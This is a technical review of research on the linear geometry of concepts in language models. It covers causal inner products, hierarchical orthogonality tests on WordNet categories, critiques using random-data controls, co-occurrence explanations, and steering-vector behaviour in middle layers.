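Testing 15 sentences might seem to make the result about log-odds more reliable. It does not, because the change is the same in all of them. If w is the male-to-female direction, adding α Cov(γ)⁻¹w to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by

α w′ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(King) − γ(king))

All the vectors in this expression come from the stored table, so one could compute the change without running the model on any text. The change is α times the causal inner product between the male-to-female direction and the difference for one capitalization pair. The heatmap shows the same inner product, but with the difference averaged over 34 such pairs.

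The steering results therefore repeat the vocabulary measurement in different units. They confirm that the researchers did the arithmetic correctly, but they are not independent evidence that the model uses these directions when it processes text. Park, Choe and colleagues note in the caption to their intervention table that the change does not depend on the context.

The context still affects which token ranks first, because each token's starting score depends on it. As the intervention gets stronger, each score changes linearly, at a rate that is the same in every context. In the table above, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" therefore rise by the same amount in all three sentences, but "queen" becomes the top token at different strengths in the first two and never does in the third.

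An unwanted output can therefore rank first when the steering is too weak to reach the target. Park, Nief and colleagues show this for the image-matching model MetaCLIP-2, starting from the text "a photo of one cat" and adding a probe for the contrast between cat and dog. At intermediate strengths, the top-ranked image showed a cat together with a dog, because its score, plotted against steering strength, lay above the point where the lines for the other cat and dog images crossed.

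### WordNet categories in Gemma and LLaMA-3

To test the theory of hierarchies, Park, Choe and colleagues took many categories with known parents from WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning into synsets. They treated each synset as an attribute, whose tokens were all the words in that synset and in the synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. They merged any parent that had only one child with that child, and if a child had several parents, they used one of them.

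The paper's formula for the concept vectors is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating a group from everything else. The study computed the formula's regularized covariance matrix with the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which blends the measured matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Averaging a category's vectors gave similar directions, but the projections of the category's words were more spread out.

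When a category has as few as 50 tokens and the space has 2,048 dimensions, a direction can fit the words used to find it without meaning anything. Park, Choe and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from 70% of a category's tokens and tested it on the remaining 30%. They divided the projections by the vector's length so that the theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun synsets, the test words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. This is the study's strongest result because the test words were not used to estimate the vectors.

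The test is easier than it looks, however, because recognizing "Dogs" after training on "dog" requires less generalization than recognizing a new animal. A noun can contribute four tokens, such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", so a category with 50 tokens may contain as few as 13 nouns. The paper does not mention keeping the forms of a word on the same side of the split. If the split was random, about 97% of the test tokens from such a group of four had at least one other form of the same word in the training set.

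### Right angles and similar siblings

Part (a) of the theorem on hierarchies predicts that a parent's vector is orthogonal to the child's vector minus the parent's. Across the noun hierarchy in Gemma-2B, the cosine between them was close to zero. It remained close to zero when the researchers drew a separate 70% sample of tokens for every synset, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. They also compared the results with random parents and with shuffled word vectors to test whether the orthogonality depends on meaning. Part (d), which concerns successive steps down the hierarchy, held equally well.

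The verb hierarchy in Gemma-2B and the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B showed the same pattern. When the researchers centered Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer near zero. The causal inner product is therefore necessary in Gemma for hierarchies as well as for word pairs.

The study also compared the cosines between all the noun vectors with the distances between synsets in WordNet. Synsets that are close in the hierarchy, including siblings such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors. The theorem does not require this similarity, so the model also seems to place related categories near one another. This complicates composition. The estimated vectors are close to the average word vectors of their categories, and siblings have a positive cosine, so adding the vector for "mammal" probably makes bird words somewhat more likely too.

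WordNet divides animals into some unfamiliar groups, such as chordates, so for their pictures of polytopes the researchers asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand. In the pictures, the words cluster at the corners of the polytopes, and the triangle for mammal, bird and fish is roughly at right angles to the vector for "animal". The researchers computed these vectors from the complete lists, so the pictures illustrate the theory but do not test it on new words.

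### Steering a parent category

Park, Choe and colleagues used three pairs of contrasts to test whether adding a parent concept's vector changes the log-odds between its child concepts. In each case, they scaled the parent contrast to length 1, added it to the context embedding, and computed the change in log-odds for every pair of words that shows the parent contrast and every pair that shows a contrast between two of its children. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of these changes.

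| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast between children | Change in the children's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the vectors are selective. Adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplies the odds of a typical animal word over a typical plant word by about 170 but hardly changes the odds of mammal words over reptile words.

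For individual words, the standard deviation matters more than the average. A shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, changes the odds between a mammal word and a reptile word by a factor of 3.4. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of the pairs change by more than this in one direction or the other, and about one in twenty by a factor of more than 11. The average is near zero because shifts towards mammals and reptiles cancel, but the theorem on lengths requires each shift to be zero. Steering towards animals may therefore also change which animal the model prefers.

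Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 along every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 produces shifts in the log-odds between random pairs of tokens that have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The spread for mammal and reptile words is only slightly smaller, at 1.22, and the spread for crystal and food words is larger. By this measure, adding the parent's vector preserves the log-odds between two individual words little better than adding a random vector of the same length would.

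The parent vectors look better when one compares the side effect with the intended effect. The standard deviation among the children is 24% of the change in the parent's own log-odds for plant to animal, 16% for fluid to solid, and 8% for scientist to contestant. Both effects grow in proportion to the vector's strength, so changing the strength does not change these ratios. For example, raising the log-odds of animals over plants by 10 would shift the log-odds of mammal and reptile word pairs with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

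The intended effects in this table are probably inflated, though, because the vectors were estimated from all the tokens, including those in the measured pairs. The test with held-out words avoided this problem. The inflation can be large. If one drew two lists of 50 random tokens in 2,048 dimensions, subtracted the first list's average from the second's, and scaled the result to length 1, adding this vector would raise the second list relative to the first by about 9, even though neither list represents a concept. Longer lists inflate the effect less, which may partly explain why a broad contrast such as plant to animal has the smallest value in the table.

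### One vector at a time

None of these experiments added the vectors of two different contrasts together. In LLaMA-2, the researchers added one vector at a time, for sex, capitalization or a third concept. In Gemma, they added only the vector for the parent contrast. This is the vector for "animal" minus the vector for "plant", so it combines two vectors but represents only one contrast.

The omission matters little for log-odds at the output layer, because the effect of adding two vectors is the sum of their separate effects. The LLaMA-2 plots are therefore enough to work out how the vectors for sex and capitalization would together affect "king", "queen" and "King". The Gemma table is less complete. It shows how the plant-to-animal vector affects the choice between mammals and reptiles, but not how the mammal-to-reptile vector affects the choice between plants and animals. The theory predicts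 an unintended effect in the second case, and additive composition depends on both effects.

An experiment that added the vectors for sex and capitalization together could have shown whether "Queen" becomes the most likely continuation or whether some other token gains more probability. The "her" that appeared after "usually a" suggests that another token could gain more.

### Languages and their families

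Languages are a harder test because they come in families and share words and spelling rules. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the same methods to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). The eight languages form 28 bilingual contrasts, and the study added three contrasts unrelated to language. It tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. The same study also appears as *Separability and Hierarchical Structure in Multilingual LLM Representations*, which should not count as a second replication.

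The word pairs came from a bilingual dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other languages. In the leave-one-out test, simple contrasts such as male to female stood out clearly from random word pairs, and most bilingual contrasts stood out partly. Contrasts between closely related languages, or involving languages that are probably rare in the training data, had the weakest directions. Dutch to Swedish, for example, was weak but still distinguishable from chance.

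Under the causal inner product, most pairs of bilingual contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The study describes such contrasts as separable, but contrasts such as English to French and German to Spanish can be orthogonal without being causally separable. If the eight languages formed a regular simplex, the 210 pairs of contrasts with no language in common would be orthogonal, and the 168 pairs that share a language would not.

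The deviations from this pattern are more revealing, and the study itself puts more weight on them, because whitening can make unrelated directions nearly orthogonal in any case. The overlaps that remain follow known relationships between languages. The reason is easiest to see by multiplying out an example, with each language's name standing for its vector:

(german − french)·(english − spanish) = german·english + french·spanish − german·spanish − french·english

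If related languages have more similar vectors than unrelated ones, the first two terms outweigh the last two and the result is positive. The French-to-German and Spanish-to-English directions then overlap, even though they share no language, because both go from a Romance language to a Germanic one. Adding both vectors would push the output towards Germanic languages more strongly than is needed for either contrast.

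Relationships within a language family have the same effect. In Qwen3-4B, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, probably because Portuguese resembles Spanish more closely than Italian does. The German-to-English and male-to-female directions did not separate them. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with capitalization, as in LLaMA-2.

In all three models, the languages of each family formed a shape like a simplex. For example, the four Germanic languages were the corners of a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the vector for Germanic as a whole. Even random vectors would form a tetrahedron, so the distances between the corners are more informative. These distances were shorter between languages that are more alike, whereas the corners of a regular simplex are all equally far apart.

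This study, too, added only one vector at a time, with strengths from 0 to 1. The log-odds of the target words moved in the expected direction for many contrasts, by amounts that varied with the language pair and the tokenization. Control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context. A vector that makes a French next token more likely does not ensure a French sentence, because the model must also complete words that span several tokens and continue in French.

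## Controls with meaningless data and explanations from word statistics

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots in the blog track of the ICLR 2025 conference, argues that meaningless data also produce right angles between concept vectors. If so, these right angles are not evidence about meaning.

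### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

Golechha and colleagues kept the code and settings of Park, Choe and colleagues' 2024 study and changed the data. They asked ChatGPT for words for six emotions, such as "mirth" and "bliss" for joy, and for five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. One nonsense category begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". In a third test, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

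The plots looked much like the originals. Words for joy lay at right angles to the vector for sadness, the nonsense categories formed simplices, and the animal categories formed simplices even with untrained vectors. Golechha and colleagues attribute these results to whitening and the large number of dimensions.

The test data have flaws. The words "displeasure" and "disdain" appear under both anger and disgust, which makes those two vectors more similar. ChatGPT's nonsense lists are not fully random, because they consist mostly of names for objects and living things. When a reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, simplices still appeared, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

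### Near-orthogonality in high dimensions

The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions is a sum of n terms, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/n². The sum has a variance of 1/n, so its standard deviation is 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. About 95% of random pairs in that space are therefore within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

Whitening has a similar effect on vectors that are not random. If the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening gives all k token vectors pairwise cosines of −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six tokens, because it includes subtracting the average vector. According to the critique, the vectors become exactly orthogonal, but this is true only after a shift of the origin, which changes no probabilities.

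Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far too many for exact orthogonality, but whitening still fixes the typical cosine. If k whitened vectors in n dimensions all have the same length, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is

(k − n) / (n(k − 1)) ≈ 1/n

This holds for both trained and untrained models. The typical cosine is again about 0.022, so the critics are right that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal to each other.

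Individual pairs can still differ greatly from the average, though. If every token had a cosine of 0.3 with 100 related tokens, these pairs would account for only about 7% of the average squared cosine. Whitening can therefore leave related words clearly similar. A large whitened cosine, such as those between some of the language contrasts, is informative, while a cosine near zero usually isn't.

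Nearly orthogonal vectors can still interfere with one another. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes how neural networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature perturbs others. Among 10,000 random directions in Gemma's space, the one closest to a given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. If the vector and this closest direction each represented a concept, and their unembedding differences had the same length, steering that moves the vector's concept by 10 in log-odds would move the other by about 0.9.

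### Simplices and clusters from random words

The critique's argument about polytopes does not depend on whitening. The convex hull of k vectors has at most k − 1 dimensions, so it has no volume in a higher-dimensional space, and another random vector will almost certainly lie outside it. Any five lists of words should therefore form a simplex. With more vectors than dimensions, the shape is no longer a simplex, but a new random vector in Gemma's space would still be likely to fall inside the hull of the others only once there were about 2^1024/2048 of them, a number with more than 300 digits.

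Park, Choe and colleagues built the abstract of the study's 2024 workshop version partly around simplices. In the later version, they refer to polytopes and leave the proof about simplices to an appendix. Park, the first author, replied to the critics that the contribution is giving concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. He added that the theory also predicts that the words of each category gather at its corner, although in practice they scatter a little.

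Nonsense categories also pass this test if the plotted tokens are the same ones used to compute the vectors. Suppose a category's vector is the average of 100 unrelated tokens. Each token contributes a hundredth of that average, so it has a positive dot product with it. If the projections are rescaled so that those of the 100 tokens average 1, their standard deviation is about 0.22. The projections of all other tokens scatter around 0 with the same standard deviation, so the two clusters are more than four standard deviations apart.

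Testing words left out of the calculation distinguishes real categories from nonsense ones. A held-out word from a nonsense category projects to about 0, like any other word. Park, Choe and colleagues included this control in their later version by shuffling the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "France". The projections of held-out words averaged close to 0 with the shuffled vectors and close to 1 with the real ones. Neither whitening nor high dimensionality explains this difference.

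Shuffling also destroys the similarity between forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dogs", so the control doesn't show how much of the real result comes from that similarity.

### Nested lists

Some, but not all, parts of the theorem on hierarchies follow from near-orthogonality alone. Part (b) says that a parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children's vectors. If all three vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another, this holds whatever they represent. The same is true of part (c), which concerns two contrasts at different levels. Pictures showing "animal" at right angles to the contrast between mammal and bird are therefore weak evidence.

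Part (a) is different because it requires the parent and child vectors to overlap by a specific amount. The critique derives it for an invented hierarchy of six letters with orthogonal vectors, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. It defines the vector for "blegg" as the sum a + b + c. As in the earlier example with six words, part (a) fails for this sum but holds for the average, (a + b + c)/3. Parts (b) and (c) hold for both.

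When concept vectors are averages of token vectors, part (a) holds if mammals lie as far along the animal vector, on average, as animals in general do. The dot product of the mammal vector with the animal vector is the average projection of mammal words onto the animal vector, multiplied by that vector's length. The squared length of the animal vector is the same quantity for all animal words. When the token vectors are orthogonal and equally long, every word in the parent's list lies equally far along the parent's vector, so part (a) holds for any sublist.

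Park, Choe and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix. Their example is the list "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a longer list that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Their shuffled control with complete lists confirmed the result, because the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors stayed near zero. This measurement therefore does not distinguish a semantic hierarchy from an arbitrary one.

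If the lists are complete, so that the children divide up all of the parent's words, the parent's average is the average of the children's averages, weighted by their numbers of words. The dot products in part (a), weighted in the same way, then sum to exactly zero for any vectors and any inner product, so only their spread around zero is informative. Park, Choe and colleagues use a formula that is not a plain average, but they describe its results as similar to one.

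### Sampling each list separately

When Park, Choe and colleagues sampled 70% of the tokens separately for parent and child, the cosine stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors. They call this value highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. Its magnitude is about nine times the standard deviation for random pairs.

The value −0.2 follows from the sampling. Suppose the token vectors are orthogonal and have squared length n, and the parent has N words. The squared length of the parent's sampled average is n/(0.7N). Its dot product with the child's average is only n/N in expectation, because 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's sample and so have no overlap with the parent's vector. The dot product of the parent with the child minus the parent is therefore

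n/N − n/(0.7N) ≈ −0.43 n/N

This gives a cosine of −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.19 if three times as many, and −0.10 if ten times.

Real animal words resemble one another, so leaving some of them out barely changes the animal vector, and this shortfall almost disappears. The test can therefore separate real categories from arbitrary nested lists, which the test with complete lists could not do. It can do this largely because words in a category have something in common, as the held-out words also showed. The test also shows that the words of a typical child category lie about as far along the parent's vector as the parent's other words.

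### Random parents

The later version of the study has another baseline that replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then "far from 0", and Park, Choe and colleagues take this to show that the orthogonality is not merely a byproduct of high-dimensional geometry.

However, near-orthogonality itself produces values far from zero in this test. Let c be the child's vector and r the random parent's, and suppose they are orthogonal. The cosine between c − r and r is then

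−|r| / √(|c|² + |r|²)

This is −0.71 if the two vectors are equally long, −0.45 if the random parent's vector is half as long as the child's, and −0.89 if it is twice as long. For part (d), which compares successive steps down the hierarchy, random parents and grandparents would give −0.5 if all the vectors were orthogonal and equally long. A space full of nearly orthogonal vectors should therefore produce values far from zero.

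The random-parent baseline rules out the explanation that subtracting any concept's vector from any other's gives a result at right angles to the vector subtracted. Real parents pass because their vectors overlap with their children's, whereas random parents' vectors mostly don't. But the parent of an invented category would also pass if its word list included all the child's words. The baseline can't distinguish shared meaning from shared words, so the shuffled test with separate samples is the more useful control.

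The table compares real and shuffled vectors for the main measurements.

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rescaled projection of held-out words | About 1 | About 0 |
| Parent against child minus parent, complete lists | Cosine about 0 | Cosine about 0 |
| Parent against child minus parent, separate 70% samples | Cosine about 0 | Cosine about −0.2 |
| Similarity of siblings, such as mammal and bird | Positive cosine | Cosine about 0 |
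| A few categories form a simplex | Yes | Yes |

The critique is right about simplices and complete lists, but it does not explain the results for held-out words, the results for separate samples or the similarity of siblings. The disagreement is partly about which version of the study is being criticized. Golechha and colleagues designed their tests for the first version, and Park agreed that that version's experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The critics described the shuffling controls in the later version as much better. In their conference poster, they nevertheless present the ICLR version as their target and say that random data give similar results, which is true of only some of the measurements.

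### The dispute over joy and sadness

The critics expected joy and sadness to be negatively correlated, and they use a plot of emotion words as evidence that the two are orthogonal instead. Park pointed out that this plot shows the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotion in general, without a vector for joy. It shows only that words for joy have a projection of about zero on the sadness vector, which the theorem on lengths predicts for every word that isn't sad, whether joyful or neutral.

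According to the critics, the study's authors also replied that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts should make words for both more likely. If so, their vectors need not be negatively correlated under the causal inner product. This reply works if joy and sadness are two separate attributes, but not if they are two ends of one contrast. The critics were still concerned about what the orthogonality means for steering.

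### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

The controls show that some of the geometry depends on the words, but they don't explain how it arises. Park, Choe and colleagues start from the idea that a concept vector should change one concept and leave others alone. In May 2026, Nava and Wyart proposed a simpler explanation, that the geometry comes from how often words appear near each other in text.

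They compare the probability P(i, j) that words i and j occur together with the probability P(i)P(j) that one would expect if the words were independent:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. When the two probabilities are similar, M is close to the logarithm of their ratio. Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, produces vectors whose dot products approximately equal M.

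Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in English Wikipedia within a window of 16 words, giving closer pairs more weight. They selected 11,735 nouns that have a clear place in WordNet and are single tokens in Gemma. The average of M fell steadily with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, and the curve

f(s) = 1.967 e^(−1.235s)

fitted it well, where s is the number of steps. Each extra step reduces the value by about 71%. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart, and "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, via "animal". The decline remained when the researchers compared only pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth. Individual pairs deviate from the curve, which describes only the average.

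### From broad divisions to narrow ones

The theory replaces each value of M with the average for its distance, then derives the resulting vectors. In a tree of seven words, for example, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The fitted curve gives all 49 dot products between their vectors.

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of seven numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and it measures how far the words spread out along the corresponding direction. Exchanging "bird" and "fish" leaves every distance in the table unchanged, as does exchanging the whole plant branch with the animal branch. Because of this symmetry, each eigenvector can either depend only on a word's level in the tree or contrast the two branches below one word. The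 four largest eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plant words against animal words |
| 1.80 | "Flower" against "tree" |
| 1.80 | "Bird" against "fish" |

The broad division comes before the narrow ones because it includes more levels of the tree. Contrasting only "plant" and "animal" would give 1.80, the same as contrasting "bird" and "fish". But "plant" is also similar to "flower" and "tree", and "animal" to "bird" and "fish", so including these lower words raises the value to 2.71. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for complete binary trees of any depth, provided that M depends only on distance and f is positive and decreasing.

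This prediction is more specific than right angles between parents and children. In the earlier example with six orthonormal word vectors, every part of the theorem on hierarchies held exactly, but the vectors showed no order from broad to narrow because they spread out equally in all directions. So finding that order in a real model is evidence for something that hierarchical orthogonality alone does not imply.

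To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each of 21 starting words. They measured how much the leading eigenvectors of real word vectors overlapped with the predicted ones, comparing whole groups of eigenvectors because those with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. The word2vec vectors, which they computed directly from the co-occurrence table, matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. So did Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, with or without whitening. Both also did better than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and shuffled only which word each one belonged to.

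### Approximate right angles from word statistics

Nava and Wyart then applied the test for part (a) to artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve alone, without using a language model. Following Park, Choe and colleagues, they drew a separate 70% sample for each synset. The cosines between each parent and the child minus the parent were close to zero in both the artificial vectors and Gemma, though they varied more in the artificial vectors.

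The seven-word tree shows why the angles are close to 90 degrees, but not exactly. Let the vector for the concept "animal" be the average of the vectors for the words "animal", "bird" and "fish", and let the concept "bird" contain only its own word. The cosine between the parent and the child minus the parent is then −0.04. It is negative because "bird" falls slightly below the average along the parent's vector. "Fish" lies equally far along it because the tree is symmetric, but the word "animal" lies farther because it is one step from each of them, while they are two steps from each other. One level up, with "organism" as the parent and "animal" as the child, the cosine is −0.02.

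So part (a) holds approximately in this model because siblings are equally typical of their parent, not because anything keeps the concepts from interfering. The deviation occurs even without noise in the data, whereas the account of Park, Choe and colleagues would lead us to expect such deviations to come from imperfect training.

Nava and Wyart also use a random-parent baseline, whose values are again far from zero. This adds little, for the reason given above. The co-occurrence curve is stronger evidence because it reproduces both the near-zero cosines for real parents and the order of the eigenvectors.

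These results show that word statistics alone can produce the geometry, but not that they are its only cause in Gemma. Gemma learns by predicting the next token from a long context rather than by factorising a table of word pairs, and Nava and Wyart say that extending their theory to transformer training remains a challenge. Their tests also exclude words with several competing meanings. Still, their conclusion that the structure "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it" fits the evidence better than the claim that a model must have learned a special mechanism for hierarchies.

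### Earlier explanations of linear directions

In an earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) addressed why concepts have directions at all. They modelled language as produced by hidden two-valued concepts and argued that linear directions arise from the objective of predicting the next token together with the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to settle on certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Park, Choe and colleagues cite this work to explain why linear representations exist and limit themselves to describing their structure.

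Jiang and colleagues give the training method a large role, while Nava and Wyart derive the hierarchy from the text itself. The two accounts are compatible, since training could favour linear directions while word statistics determine how those directions are arranged. Nava and Wyart also cite earlier work that derives the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" from co-occurrence, assuming that attributes such as gender determine which words occur together. If that assumption holds, separable contrasts and hierarchies may both come from the same kind of data.

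### Using this geometry for addition

A statistical origin does not by itself make vectors less useful for steering. At the output layer, the effect of adding a vector depends only on its dot products with the unembedding vectors, however the model acquired them. In the seven-word tree, adding the vector for "bird" to a context embedding has these effects:

| Word | Change in score |
|---|---|
| "bird" | +1.97 |
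| "animal" | +0.57 |
| "fish" | +0.17 |
| "flower" | +0.01 |

Adding the concept vector for birds raises "fish" by about 8% as much as "bird", whereas an exact vector would leave "fish" unchanged. Steering towards one category therefore also favours related ones a little, and this effect shrinks with distance in the hierarchy.

Contrasts between concepts work better. Adding the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "fish" changes only the scores of those two words. The other five words are equally far from both, so the two contributions to their scores cancel. Adding "animal" minus "plant" raises the scores of "bird" and "fish" equally, so the odds between them don't change. Adding a broad contrast therefore doesn't affect a narrower one, as the theory of Park, Choe and colleagues requires. Symmetry in the word statistics is enough to produce this result, even though the parent and child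 concept vectors in this model aren't exactly orthogonal.

Real text is less symmetric. If Wikipedia mentioned plants with fish more often than with birds, the vector from "bird" to "fish" would also raise the scores of plant words. If concept directions come only from word statistics, there is no reason to expect training to remove such associations, because they reflect real regularities in the text. There is also no reason to expect opposites to point in opposite directions, since texts about joy often mention sadness too. The off-target effects of a concept vector are therefore likely to involve words that often appear with the concept in text, and someone could check for these before steering.

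If the geometry comes from word statistics, models trained on similar text should arrange concepts similarly. Yao and colleagues asked for evidence of such stability before anyone attributes a geometry to more than one particular model. The agreement between word2vec and Gemma is a first indication, although it concerns the broad arrangement rather than the vectors for individual concepts.

Meaningless vectors can pass a test of addition too. Adding the average vector of a list of random tokens makes those tokens more likely. Adding a second such vector, computed from different tokens, makes both lists more likely, each by about as much as its own vector does alone. These vectors can't raise the probability of a word that was not on their lists, so an experiment on adding concepts also has to measure words that weren't used to compute the vectors.

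## Concept geometry inside the network

The theorems and most of the measurements so far concern the last layer, but people usually steer models by adding vectors in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of refusal, sycophancy and four other behaviours in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. In the middle layers, we can't read a direction's effect from a table of unembedding vectors.

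### What changes before the last layer

Let h be the activation, meaning the running vector after some middle layer, and let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that the context embedding is f(h). Adding a small vector u to h changes the context embedding by about Ju. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each coordinate of the context embedding changes with each coordinate of h. If d is again γ(queen) − γ(king), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by about

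d·(Ju) = (J′d)·u

The vector J′d is therefore the middle layer's counterpart of d. Unlike d, it changes with context because J depends on h, so a steering vector that is selective in one sentence may not be in another.

The effects of larger vectors also interact. Let K be the matrix of second derivatives of the log-odds with respect to h. Adding both u and v changes the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects plus about u′Kv. At the output layer K is zero, so the effects sum exactly. In a middle layer, doubling both vectors roughly quadruples the extra term, so two vectors whose effects nearly sum at low strength may deviate substantially from that sum at high strength.

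The theory of hierarchies also relies on each word having one fixed vector, whereas the activation for "dog" depends on the sentence. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations of about 1,000 words moved between a neutral prompt and five others, which asked, for example, about a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each prompt, the words' movements typically deviated from the average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees, and abstract words deviated more than concrete ones. If a prompt simply added one vector, every word would move in the same direction. Adding one fixed vector is therefore a useful approximation of a context's effect, but it leaves out a large part that is specific to each word.

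### Four candidate inner products

Researchers have used at least four inner products to compare two steering vectors u and v in a middle layer.

| Inner product | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | u′v | The coordinates that the model happens to use are meaningful |
| Whitened by activations | u′Cov(h)⁻¹v | A direction matters less if activations vary widely along it |
| Borrowed from the vocabulary | u′Cov(γ)v | The layer uses the same coordinates as the last layer |
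| Pulled back from the output | u′J′Cov(γ \| λ)Jv | The vectors are small, and only their effect on the next token matters |

The default inner product inside the network is Euclidean. Like raw angles at the last layer, it depends on the choice of coordinates, but it is partly stable across training runs. Picozzi (2026, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*) ranked pairs of texts by the distance between their mid-layer activations in each of ten independently trained models. The rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.88 for rankings based on distances between the models' output distributions.

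Whitening by activations suits probes better than steering vectors. Multiplying the difference between two classes' average activations by Cov(h)⁻¹ gives a standard probe for telling the classes apart. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues that whitening also makes probes less dependent on features that only happen to correlate with the right answer. But Sadeghi and Becker's results showed that a better probe is not necessarily a better steering vector. At the last layer, multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ does the reverse, turning a probe into a steering vector.

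This kind of whitening also needs a lot of data, because with fewer texts than dimensions it generally makes all the texts equidistant, as it does with tokens. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that the whitened cosine between two directions falls from 0.47 in the first layer to about −0.2 in the deep layers. It estimates each covariance matrix from 600 activations, which can vary along at most 599 directions. Along any others, the inner product depends on a small constant that the method adds to make the matrix invertible.

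*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses covariance in a more targeted way. It takes activations from classes that steering should not affect, and penalises directions along which any of these classes varies or lies far from the common centre. This comes closer to meeting the requirement that a steering vector leave other concepts unchanged, but it protects only the classes someone has listed.

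### Borrowing the vocabulary's covariance

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) estimates directions for concepts without word pairs, such as truthfulness. Nguyen and Leng took pairs of prompts, for example a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one, and subtracted their activations. They then scaled each difference to length 1 and treated the results as random draws scattered around one true direction. Under these assumptions, the direction that makes the observed differences most probable is the direction of their sum after scaling.

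This method uses the inner product only for scaling. Nguyen and Leng measured lengths with both the Euclidean inner product and Cov(γ), and got nearly the same directions in LLaMA-2's chat models. They attribute this to the vocabulary, which varies by similar amounts in most directions in these models. The agreement is weak evidence that the choice of inner product doesn't matter, because both versions add up the same differences with different weights. The inner product has a much larger effect on the angle between two concepts or on converting a probe into a steering vector. Nguyen and Leng tested steering with their directions only at the last layer.

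*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) uses a stricter control. It tests how well concept vectors transfer from one language to another in 17 models after whitening with the vocabulary's covariance matrix, then repeats the test with a fake matrix that has the same variances but random directions. The real matrix beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no clear advantage.

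Their formula, though, multiplies the vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which is the correct whitening for unembedding vectors. For activations, the causal inner product requires Cov(γ)^(1/2), as in Nguyen and Leng's version. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this formula than against the causal inner product.

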